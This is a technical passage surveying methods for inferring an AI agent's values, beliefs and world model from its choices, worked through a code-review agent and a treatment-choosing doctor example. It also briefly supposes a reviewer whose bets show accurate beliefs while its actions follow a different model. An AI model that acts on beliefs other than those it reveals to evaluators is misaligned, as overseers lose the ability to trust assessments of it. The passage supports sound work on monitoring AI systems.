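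The bounds depend on what the agent believes. Caplin and Martin assume rational expectations, reasoning that the agent has learned from experience how its choices tend to turn out. The agent must have an accurate view of how often the changes it ships and the changes it holds are faulty, but not of the tests themselves. The reviewer with a ratio of 20 that believes the tests catch 99% of faults fails this condition. It ships on every pass, so it produces exactly the record above, but its ratio is far outside the interval. The two limits also change if the agent's prior is unknown.

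### What narrows the interval

An agent that makes no mistakes reveals very little about its values. If it ships every good change and no faulty one, its choices are consistent with any positive ratio. If it ships 60% of good changes and 50% of faulty ones, the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, because the agent often has to decide which mistake to risk.

Different fault rates also help bound the agent's values, as long as the agent knows the rates and keeps the same values. Suppose the same agent reviews two more batches.

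| Share faulty | Good changes shipped | Faulty changes shipped | Possible L/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.14 to 3 |
| 20% | 95% | 60% | 0.5 to 6.33 |
| 80% | 70% | 10% | 0.08 to 1.75 |

Only ratios from 0.5 to 1.75 fit all three batches.

The observer may also recover part of what the agent saw. Suppose the observer learns that the original record, in which half of the changes were faulty, had three kinds of test report. Of the good changes, 60% passed cleanly, 30% passed with warnings and 10% failed. For faulty changes, the figures were 5%, 25% and 70%. The agent shipped every change that passed, with or without warnings. After a pass with warnings, the odds that a change is good are 6 to 5, so the ratio can't be above 1.2.

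The earlier limit of 3 was correct but loose, because it averaged the agent's beliefs after the two kinds of pass. Caplin and Dean (2014) call this average the "revealed posterior" in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. Here it is a 75% chance that a shipped change is good, while the agent's actual belief was 92% after a clean pass and 55% after a pass with warnings. They prove that an agent's real information is always at least as good as the information its choices reveal.

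### Predicting behaviour without knowing the information

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied the reverse problem. They took the values as given and asked what behaviour is possible if the players in a game may have any extra information. Their answer is a set of outcomes called Bayes correlated equilibria. An outcome is in the set if a mediator who knows the state could produce it by privately recommending to each player an action that the player is willing to take. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) restates their theorem that these are exactly the outcomes that ordinary equilibrium play could produce under some additional information. With a single player, the condition is the inequality above, except that u is now known and P(a | s) is not.

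An operator could use this to bound what an agent might do with tools the operator knows nothing about. If half of all changes are faulty and L/B is 2, the agent will ship faulty changes at most half as often as good ones, so it will never ship more than half of the faulty changes, whatever it sees.

Past behaviour can make such predictions more precise. Suppose L/B was 1 when the agent shipped 90% of good changes and 30% of faulty ones, and the operator then doubles the loss from a fault. Let g and f be the new shares of good and faulty changes that the agent ships. If the agent's information stays the same, g and f must satisfy two conditions.

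- The agent could go on making its old decisions, so it must do at least as well as they would under the new loss. This gives g − 2f ≥ 0.3.
- The new decisions were available before, so they can't beat the old ones under the old loss. This gives g − f ≤ 0.6.

Together, these mean the agent will ship at most 30% of faulty changes and between 30% and 90% of good ones. Without the earlier record, the operator could conclude only that the agent will ship at most 50% of faulty changes, and could not bound the share of good ones. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) develops this approach for games, using past outcomes to narrow down the players' information and then predicting the effect of a change in payoffs.

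In practice the bounds can be too wide to be useful. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) used Bayes correlated equilibrium to predict the effect of a policy change on restaurant chains, and the bounds did not rule out any probability of Burger King entering a market. The paper gets narrower bounds by requiring outcomes to be stable, which is a further assumption about behaviour.

### When the agent chooses what to learn

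An agent may look harder when faults become more harmful, which changes the information it has. Economists model this as rational inattention, an idea from Christopher Sims. The agent chooses what to learn to maximise its expected payoff minus a penalty for acquiring information, then acts on what it has learned.

Caplin and Dean give a test for this behaviour that works for any cost function. Besides the inequality above, it requires that the agent could not raise its total payoff by swapping its attention between situations. In their example, two states are equally likely. In one task, a correct answer is worth 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the agent is right two-thirds of the time. In another, a correct answer is worth 10 in either state, and the agent is right three-quarters of the time. Its average payoffs add up to 17.5. Swapping its attention between the tasks would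 raise this to about 17.9 without changing the total cost of attention. No cost function can therefore explain the agent's behaviour across both tasks, although its choices in each are reasonable alone.

The same reasoning can narrow the reviewer's interval. Suppose the operator triples the loss from a fault, and the agent responds by shipping 80% of good changes and 10% of faulty ones. Without any assumption about attention, the two records together allow a ratio (before the tripling) from 1/7 to 8/3. If the ratio were 2, with B equal to 1, the agent's average payoff would be 0.15 under the normal loss and 0.10 under the tripled loss, for a total of 0.25. If it swapped its attention between the two cases, it would get 0.30 under the normal loss and could get 0 under the tripled loss by holding every change. This total of 0.30 is higher, so a ratio of 2 is impossible. Repeating this test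 for every ratio leaves the range from 2/13 to 9/5.

The choices also put bounds on the cost of attention. If the ratio is 1, the agent's attention under the tripled loss must cost between 0.05 and 0.25 more per change than its normal attention. Caplin and Dean prove that choices can reveal only bounds of this kind. They also find that some natural assumptions, such as that better information costs more, don't restrict behaviour any further, so an observer can't test them.

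All this requires the observer to know how the stakes changed. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that the tests by Caplin and Dean and their successors require knowing the payoff function as well as the choices in each state. The calculation for the reviewer only partly avoids this requirement, because it tries one ratio at a time but still assumes the observer knows that the stakes tripled. If the values in each setting are entirely unknown, the test excludes much less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* adds that the observer needs at least two environments, since any choice of attention in a single environment can be justified by some cost function.

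The reviewer's mistakes might therefore mean that it cares little about faults, or that it finds them hard to detect. An observer can rule out more explanations if they know that the agent has a fixed capacity for learning rather than an unknown cost of learning. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives a test for the fixed-capacity case that is stricter than Caplin and Dean's two conditions combined.

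### Getting a single ratio

Many economists assume a particular cost, proportional to Shannon's measure of how much the agent learns about the state. The agent's choices then follow the formula

P(a | s) = P(a) exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b, s)/λ),

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall and λ is the price of information. This is the Boltzmann formula with an extra weight for actions the agent takes often.

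The reviewer ships 60% of all changes, so its overall odds of shipping are 1.5 to 1. For good changes the odds are 9 to 1, six times the overall odds, so B/λ is log 6. For faulty changes they are 3 to 7, the overall odds divided by 3.5, so L/λ is log 3.5. L/B is therefore 0.70. An observer who assumed that the agent sees the state and is Boltzmann-rational would get a different ratio from the same record.

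| Assumption about the agent | L/B |
|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser with any information | 1/7 to 3 |
| Buys information at Shannon's cost | 0.70 |
| Sees the state, Boltzmann-rational | 0.39 |
| Sees the state, perfect maximiser | Only the zero function fits |

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, work out what an observer needs to identify the parts of such a model. They keep Shannon's cost but don't fix payoffs, priors or the price of information. Identification is strongest if the observer knows that the agent's prior is correct. If the prior may be wrong, the observer needs enough variation in measured quantities that affect one part of the model and not the others. For the reviewer, this could be a bonus for shipping that changes neither the agent's expectations about faults nor the effort of reading a report. With enough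 such variation, the observer can recover the effects of the measured quantities without knowing the prior. The observer can also recover the prior, but only if agents have no unmeasured differences or the prior is close to the truth.

Kristensen and Zhu compare their work with a 2026 paper by Wang, which assumes that priors are correct and that agents have no unmeasured differences in their priors or in how difficult it is for them to get information. Wang's method also needs data in which that difficulty approaches zero, where agents see nearly everything and older methods apply.

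Some motives don't affect the final choice. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) studies an agent who expects others to judge its choice, once the state is known, against the best option that was available. In the paper's example, a doctor can add an experimental treatment to the two in the clinical guideline. The extra option raises the expected benefit to patients from 6 to 6.5, but also raises the standard for judging the doctor afterwards. If the doctor minds this scrutiny enough, they will prefer not to have the option. But once the options are fixed, the doctor chooses the same treatment with or without scrutiny. These choices reveal the doctor's private information, but to measure the aversion to scrutiny, the observer must also know which sets of options the doctor prefers.

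### A test on image classifiers

*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applies these tests to 200 neural networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The true class is the state and the network's label is the action. What the network has learned to detect in the image corresponds to the hidden observation, and the cost of training to the cost of attention. For each of five network designs, the paper compares networks trained for 10 to 200 passes through the data.

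Every design passed the test, even when all networks of the same design had to share one utility function. A reasonably good classifier can easily meet the first condition. If the label a network gives is more likely to be right than any other label, a utility of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones satisfies the condition.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy then picked the sparsest utility function that fit, roughly the one with the smallest total size. For the VGG16 network design, this function gave correctly labelled trucks a value of 170.69 and correctly labelled ships 1.43. They interpret this as the network giving trucks about 100 times the priority of ships, but their results for the same design under two other training schedules do not support this reading.

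| Step size halved every | Value of a correct "truck" | Value of a correct "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 170.69 | 1.43 |
| 30 passes | 11.90 | 145.99 |
| 40 passes | 17.09 | 20.28 |

The inferred priorities probably reversed because many utility functions fit the network's choices, and the rule for choosing among them picks quite different ones from similar data. A small change in the training schedule seems unlikely to reverse the network's actual priorities.

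The fitted models still predicted well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with several levels of added noise, fitted a utility function at each level, and interpolated between these functions to predict accuracy at a new noise level. The error was at most 5.9 percentage points for any class. An observer can therefore predict a system's behaviour between tested conditions without having found its values.

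Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, used the same approach on a language-model agent that grades online comments on a six-level scale of hate speech. From 200 pairs of true and assigned levels, an average of fewer than six for each of the 36 possible combinations, they estimated that the agent puts the highest value on recognising the most toxic comments. They chose the utility function that satisfies the conditions by the widest margin, and they acknowledge it may not be close to the true one.

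### When part of the behaviour is out of sight

So far the observer has had a complete record of actions. In robotics, the observer often knows what the demonstrator could see but cannot watch it the whole time. Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi studied a robot that must slip past two patrolling robots after watching only part of their route. Their 2014 method skips the missing steps and fits the patrollers' rewards to the visible part of the route. In later work with colleagues, they fill in the missing steps using expectation-maximisation, treating the unseen movements, rather than the agent's beliefs, as the hidden quantity.

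In the reviewer's case, the corresponding problem is a log that is missing some decisions. An observer who skips the gaps has to assume that the agent ships as often in the missing cases as in the recorded ones. Filling in the gaps relies on the model of the agent that the observer is trying to estimate. Either method can mislead if, for example, the log tends to fail when the agent ships in a hurry.

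The observer can also allow for everything the agent might have done with changes missing from the log. Suppose the log shows that the agent shipped 85% of good changes and held 5%, and shipped 25% of faulty changes and held 65%. The other 10% of each kind are missing. The range for L/B is widest if the agent shipped all the missing good changes and held all the missing faulty ones. It would then have shipped 95% of good changes and 25% of faulty ones, and L/B could be anywhere from 1/15 to 3.8, compared with 1/7 to 3 for the complete record.

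## Recovering a hidden world model from choices

An observer who already knows what an agent wants can infer what it believes from its choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of tennis servers that relies on this inference.

Suppose a tennis player values winning the point at 1 and losing it at 0, and chooses where to serve according to the Boltzmann formula with noise σ = 0.1. The player serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40% of the time. The difference between the two expected values is 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.04, so the player believes a wide serve is about 4 percentage points more likely to win the point. An observer can't tell from these choices whether the player puts the chances at 64% and 60% or at 54% and 50%, which helps explain why the researchers had to restrict the form of the beliefs. An observer who can also change the environment can learn much more.

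### Finding where the agent switches

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how to recover a causal model from an agent's choices. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes.

The agent makes one decision, which must not affect the variables that its utility depends on. The observer knows the utility function and the list of variables, and can intervene on any of them. The observer can also mix two interventions, carrying out one with probability q and the other otherwise. The agent knows the mixture, but not which intervention the observer carried out.

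Levine uses a thermostat to show why such changes test for a world model. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to know what each mechanism does.

Levine also describes an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. In a version with numbers, exactly one of the two treatments will cure each patient, and the doctor can't see which. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. Some patients have an enzyme that may influence which treatment works, and the observer can supply the enzyme or block it. The observer wants to know θ, the probability the doctor assigns to treatment 1 working in a patient who has the enzyme.

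With probability q, the observer supplies the enzyme and changes nothing else. Otherwise, the observer makes sure that treatment 2 will work. The doctor's expected values are

treatment 1: qθ

treatment 2: q(1 − θ) + (1 − q).

When q is small, treatment 2 is better. As q rises, a doctor who thinks treatment 1 usually works in these patients will switch to it when the two values are equal, at θ = 1/(2q). If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, θ is 0.8.

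A doctor who thought treatment 1 usually failed would never switch, so in that case the observer makes treatment 1 work the rest of the time, and the equation becomes θ = 1 − 1/(2q). The observer can ask about other patients in the same way.

| With probability q, the observer | Otherwise | Doctor switches at | Belief that treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the enzyme | Treatment 2 works | q = 0.625 | 80% |
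| Blocks the enzyme | Treatment 1 works | q = 0.714 | 30% |
| Leaves the enzyme alone | Treatment 1 works | q = 0.909 | 45% |

The doctor's belief changes when the observer supplies or blocks the enzyme, so the doctor's model treats the enzyme as a cause. If the model instead had a third factor producing both the enzyme and the response to treatment, supplying the enzyme would not change the doctor's belief. The last row also gives e, the share of patients the doctor thinks have the enzyme. Solving 0.8e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.45 gives e = 30%, which completes the model the observer has recovered from the doctor's switches between two treatments.

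Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can recover the hidden world model from choices in almost all decision problems of this kind, as long as the best action depends on how the environment behaves. Their procedure starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes, solving for one probability at a time. The exceptions include problems with a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, because that variable never changes which action is best.

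The agent's choices don't have to be perfect. Suppose the doctor sometimes makes a choice that is worse than the best one by up to 0.05, a gap called regret. When the observer supplies the enzyme with probability q, the treatments differ in value by 1.6q − 1, so the doctor might switch treatments anywhere from q = 0.59 to q = 0.66. The estimate of θ could then be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the regret. If one variable influences another only weakly, the recovered model may leave that influence out.

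### How many choices the observer needs

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's exact policy under every mixture of interventions, but a real observer sees only individual choices. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer needs to recover the causal model to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on the agent's regret.

In the treatment example, if the doctor is perfectly consistent, each choice lets the observer halve the range that contains the value of q at which the doctor switches treatments. Ten choices locate it to within a thousandth. Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead draws q at random many times and counts how often the doctor picks each treatment. With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimate of θ is about 0.06, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,800 draws. If the doctor's choices can be 0.05 worse than the best, the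 estimate can also be off by up to 0.04, and more draws won't remove that error.

Larger models are harder to recover, partly because a variable with ten two-valued causes has 1,024 probabilities to estimate, one for each combination of causes. The procedure also uses its estimates for variables near the utility to calculate estimates for variables further back, so errors can build up. Levine suggests starting with two-variable models, where one can compute the identified set exactly and measure how much worse the algorithm does when it works from samples.

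### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the agent's goal instead. The agent sees the full state, which its actions may change. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The agent must also be competent enough that, for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

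Suppose a software agent can run an unreliable test on a particular build, and the observer wants to know the chance P that the test passes. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- press button A, then run the test n times and get at most k passes; or
- press button B, then run the test n times and get more than k passes.

The agent's first move shows which result it is betting on. A competent agent presses B when k is low and switches to A once the observer raises k to the median number of passes, which is within one of nP. The switching point therefore reveals P, and the observer can find every other transition probability in the same way.

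Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. With n = 10,001, even the weaker agent's choices determine P to within 0.02. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is roughly because the number of passes usually stays within about √n of its average, so the two bets are close to equally good for only about √n of the n possible values of k. Betting wrongly at those values reduces the agent's chance of success only slightly, whereas wrong bets elsewhere reduce it much more.

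Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 with goals of depth 100, and then levelled off at 0.031. For agents with only 500 steps, it levelled off at 0.155. The agents planned with models they had learned from experience, so most of the remaining error probably came from those models rather than from the extraction.

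An agent that can pursue only immediate goals reveals nothing about transition probabilities. To reach a goal in one step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error bound is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, more than four times P itself. The method also can't show which of two variables causes the other if they change in the same step, though Richens and Everitt's interventions can.

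### Agents that bet inconsistently

Both theorems assume that regret is low in every case the observer tests, and the 2025 theorem also requires a policy that never randomises. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs only low average regret and allows random choices. Let bₖ be the probability that the agent bets on "more than k". The estimate is

P̂ = (b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ − ½) / n,

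moved to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose n = 10 and the agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 onwards. Its probabilities of betting on "more than k" add up to 7, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. A perfect agent would bet this way for any P from about 0.64 to 0.74, so ten runs give only a rough figure. The estimate is also 0.65 for an agent that always bets on "more than k" up to k = 4, does so with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for k = 5 to 8, and never does so after that.

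Low average regret limits such wavering because a wrong bet costs more when the right one is nearly certain to win. If the better bet has a chance of ½ + m and the agent makes the worse one with probability w, its regret, as a share of the best possible chance, is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose P is 0.7 and the agent picks the worse bet 30% of the time. At k = 7, the better bet is "at most 7", which has a 62% chance of winning, and the agent's regret is 11%. At k = 4, the better bet is "more than 4", which has a 95% chance of winning, and the agent's regret is 29% with the same error rate.

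One version of Nayebi's bound on the average error is 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a small term of order 1/n. With n = 10,000 and an average regret of 2%, the two main terms are 0.017 and 0.03, for a total of 0.047. Longer goals increase n, which reduces the first term but not the second.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The 2025 theorem and Nayebi's version of it require an agent that sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to hidden states and random policies but, according to Nayebi, only for fully observed goals.

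If part of the state is hidden, a bet's chance of winning is an average over all the states that fit what the agent has seen, rather than a single transition probability. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same average. Suppose that in one world, 10% of the code changes that pass their tests are faulty, and every fault leads to a bug report. In another, 20% are faulty, but half of the faults never lead to a report. Any bet about future reports has the same chance of winning in both worlds, so a competent agent will make the same bets in both.

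This is a problem for inferring values. Suppose the reviewing agent cares about all faults, reported or not, and is indifferent between shipping and holding a change that has passed. Its ratio L/B is 9 if it believes it is in the first world and 4 if it believes it is in the second. The observer can't use bets about reports to determine which world the agent believes it is in.

Nayebi therefore tries to recover only the agent's predictions of what it will observe. Even here, a simple bet on whether something will happen isn't enough, because an agent that thinks the chance is 60% and one that thinks it is 90% will both bet on it. The observer can learn more by offering a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance.

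Suppose every fault leads to a bug report, and the reviewing agent sees a pass. With the original figures for the tests, it puts the chance of no report at 12/13, or 92%. The observer offers ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The agent prefers to bet on "no report" in every case but the last, so the estimate is 9/10. Nayebi proves that with K lotteries, the average squared error is at most

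2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%. If the agent's predictions change linearly with each action and observation, threshold bets like these can also recover the rule for updating those predictions.

Nayebi also shows that a competent agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for different bets. Suppose the reviewing agent has just seen a pass. The chance that the change is good is 99% if the two runs before it were also passes, but 20% if they were fails. An agent that remembers only the latest result has to bet the same way in both cases on whether the change is good. If it faces the two histories equally often, its average regret on these bets must be at least 37%. An agent that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

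For the agent to have low regret, its memory has to separate histories that fairly clearly call for opposite bets. It could do so in many ways, so this doesn't show that the agent stores a probability for each hidden state. Low regret also doesn't require the agent to draw distinctions that its tasks never test.

### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

A transition model gives the chance of each result for each action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with an example that we can restate using two test servers.

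In the first world, half of all changes pass, and each change gets the same result on both servers. In the second, every change passes on one server and fails on the other, and each server is equally likely to be the one where it passes. The chance of a pass is one half in both worlds, whichever server the agent picks. But if a change has just failed on one server, it would also have failed on the other in the first world, whereas it would have passed there in the second.

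The agent runs each change on only one server, so if its goal depends only on actual results, it will make the same choices in both worlds. Even knowing the exact transition probabilities wouldn't let the observer tell the worlds apart. The observer would also need an assumption about how the results of different actions are linked. This limits what the observer can learn about some values. For example, an agent might count a failure as worse when a different choice would have avoided it. To measure how much worse, the observer would have to know which world the agent believes it is in.

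### From the world model to the agent's own values

Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and their method derives the model from the policy and the goal. Because their method needs the goal as an input, recovering a world model this way doesn't by itself reveal an unknown goal.

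If the observer assumes the wrong goal, the recovered beliefs will be wrong too. Suppose treatment 1 has unpleasant side effects, so the doctor values a cure from it half as much as a cure from treatment 2. A doctor who believes that treatment 1 works in 80% of patients with the enzyme will now switch at q = 0.83. An observer who thinks the doctor values all cures equally will conclude that the doctor believes it works in 60% of them.

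In this case, the observer could measure the doctor's values first. Suppose the observer tells the doctor that treatment 1 will work with probability q and that treatment 2 will work otherwise. The doctor needs no other knowledge of medicine to choose. A doctor who valued both cures equally would switch at q = 1/2. This doctor switches at 2/3, which shows that a cure by treatment 1 is worth half as much to the doctor as a cure by treatment 2. The method requires the doctor to believe the observer, and the observer to control everything the doctor cares about. When an AI system's values are in question, nobody has a complete list of what it cares about.

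A two-step procedure does not need such a list. The observer first gives the agent a series of goals and infers its world model from its choices, then lets the agent act on its own goals and applies inverse reinforcement learning with that model. The second step needs the agent's beliefs, which may be false, but the theorems assume that the agent does well in the real environment, so the model they recover is close to accurate. Richens and colleagues show how to adapt their theorem by assuming instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

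Of the two reviewers with identical records, the first has an accurate view of the tests and a ratio L/B of 2, while the second believes the tests catch 99% of faults and has a ratio of 20. In the first step, the observer gives both the goal of winning bets on bug reports. From their bets, the observer learns that after a pass, the first reviewer puts the odds of good to faulty at 12 to 1 and the second at 360 to 1. In the second step, the observer makes faults more harmful. The first reviewer stops shipping after a pass when the loss is 6 times its normal size, and the second when it is 18 times. Dividing each reviewer's odds by this multiple gives their ratios, 12/6 = 2 and 360/18 = 20.

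The first step has to be very precise when the agent is nearly certain. With the ten lotteries used earlier, the second reviewer would always bet on "no report", and the observer would learn only that the reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 5% or less. The reviewer's ratio could be anything above 1.06. Adding lotteries with chances of 99% and 99.9% would narrow it to between 5.5 and 55.5.

The procedure also assumes that the agent uses the same world model for its own goals as for assigned ones. The theorems don't guarantee this. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose the second reviewer gives accurate odds of 12 to 1 when it bets, but still ships as though the tests caught 99% of faults. The observer would calculate a ratio of 12/18, or 0.67, instead of the true 20.

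Changing the fault rate wouldn't reveal this mistake. If half of all changes were faulty, both the true account and the observer's would predict that the reviewer stops shipping changes that pass the test when the loss is 4.5 times its normal size. But the observer could reveal the mistake by showing the reviewer an untested change when one in five is faulty, because an agent with a ratio of 0.67 would ship it and this reviewer holds it. Checks like this can show that the two models differ, if the observer thinks to try them.

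The agent must also pursue only the assigned goals. A reviewer that dislikes faults might care less about winning a bet if the code is faulty, much as the husband in Aumann's example might care less about money if his wife died. The observer would then infer the wrong beliefs from its bets. A reviewer that plans badly, or that doesn't try to win, can also look like one with a false world model. The observer still has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions, because the planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe also fit behaviour under assigned goals.

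Another difficulty Levine raises is that the recovered model has to use some set of variables, and the agent may not divide the world into the same ones as the observer. Levine cites work by Wentworth and Lorell on when the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must translate into one another. Without such a translation, the observer might make good predictions about bug reports and still not know which of the agent's concepts its values are about.

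Even if all these assumptions hold, the extracted model will contain small errors, because the agent isn't perfect and the goals have limited depth. Skalse and Abate showed that an arbitrarily small error in the transition law can make inverse reinforcement learning return a reward function with the wrong optimal policies. The two-step procedure therefore needs a limit on how extreme the agent's rewards for single outcomes can be, which extracting the world model doesn't provide.

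## Bounds on behaviour and values when the world model stays hidden

Recovering an agent's world model takes many experiments, and the observer of a deployed AI system may not be able to run them. The observer can still look for what must be true under every world model the agent might have. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) do this for the agent's next action. They assume the agent knows how its actions turn out in an environment the observer has watched, then work out what it might do once that environment changes. Similar reasoning gives only wide bounds on the agent's values.

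### What the observer assumes

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, which has one formula for each variable. The formula calculates the variable from its direct causes and from hidden random factors. An intervention replaces a variable's formula with a constant. The model only has to match the agent's behaviour. In their example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description predicts what bears do regardless of what they actually think.

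The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model. The utility, Y, lies between 0 and 1, and we first assume that the observer sees it too. For example, Y might be 1 when a software release goes out on time without faults and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, an agent is grounded if, for every action d,

P̂(all variables | do d) = P(all variables | do d),

where P̂ is the agent's belief and P is the real probability. A grounded agent may still be wrong about why its actions have the effects they do. Two grounded agents can therefore disagree about what would happen if somebody changed one of the mechanisms. Bellot and colleagues consider grounding a reasonable assumption for a system trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question.

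The observer also needs the real probabilities, which it can get from a record only if the agent has sometimes taken each action in each situation. The reviewer that ships on every pass and holds on every fail never ships after a fail, so its record contains no outcomes for that case.

The preference gap between two actions, d and d*, is the difference in their expected utility according to the agent's model after the environment has changed:

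Δ = Ê[Y | change, d] − Ê[Y | change, d*].

The observer doesn't know the agent's model, but can look for the smallest value of Δ among all the models that fit the record. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d*, whichever of these models it has. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

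### When the observer can rule out an action

Suppose a software agent checks each release by running either the full test suite or a quick scan. The test servers are lightly loaded for 80% of releases, and for those the full suite leads to success 90% of the time and the quick scan 30%. The operator now buys enough servers to keep the load always light, and tells the agent. Could the agent decide to rely on the scan?

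The purchase changes nothing for the 80% of releases that would have had a light load anyway. For the other 20%, the record shows only what happened under a heavy load. Their results under a light load might differ from those of the first group, since the load may be heavy just before deadlines, when releases are also more complicated. The agent could believe that, under a light load, the full suite would fail on all of these releases and the scan would succeed on all of them. Even then, its expected values would be

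full suite: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

quick scan: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44.

The full suite leads by at least 0.28, so the observer can rule out the scan.

This is a case of the paper's first theorem. Suppose the intervention sets a variable to the value z, which it already had with probability P(z) whichever action the agent took. Let a and b be the success rates of d and d* when the variable has that value. If the agent has no other information to go on, the observer can rule out d* in favour of d exactly when

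P(z)(a − b) > 1 − P(z).

If this condition fails for every alternative d, the observer can't rule out d*, because some world model that fits the record makes d* at least as good as each alternative. Since a − b is at most 1, the condition can hold only if z occurred more than half the time. An observer therefore can't use this theorem to predict how an agent will respond when something rare becomes universal.

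Predictions are harder when the agent acts on further information, which Bellot and colleagues call the context, c. With a and b now measured within that context, the smallest possible gap is

[a P(c, z) − b P(c, z) − (1 − P(z))] / [P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)],

again assuming that these probabilities are the same for both actions. Suppose the agent sees that a release is urgent, that urgent releases make up half of those with a light load, and that the success rates are still 90% and 30%. The full suite's guaranteed lead falls from 0.28 to 0.07. If urgent releases make up only a quarter, the smallest possible gap is −0.2, and the observer can't rule out the scan. For all the observer knows, the agent believes that every one of the remaining 20% of releases would be urgent if the load were light, and in a rare context those unknown cases could outnumber the known ones.

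The formula uses the results of the agent's actions but not how often the agent chose each one. An engineer who tried both kinds of check on random releases could calculate the same bound without watching the agent. The theorem turns these results into a prediction by assuming that the agent knows them and wants the success that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work by James Robins and Charles Manski around 1990 on bounding the effects of treatments from incomplete data.

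### A medical case where nothing follows

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, two of them with high blood pressure, and neither the system nor the observer can tell the types apart. The system knows how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The question is which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that always causes high blood pressure.

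| Patient type | Blood pressure | What works now | What works after the second drug, model 1 | What works after the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Low | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Low | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

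Both world models fit the record perfectly, and they agree about the patients whose blood pressure was already high. In the first model, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0.

The theorem gives the full range of possibilities. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 40% of the total, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The smallest possible lead for treatment 1 is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.4, which is what the second model gives. The smallest possible lead for treatment 0 is 0.4 × (0.5 − 1) − 0.6 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The record narrows treatment 1's possible lead from between −1 and 1 to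 between −0.4 and 0.8, but that isn't enough to predict a choice.

### More environments, and vaguer changes

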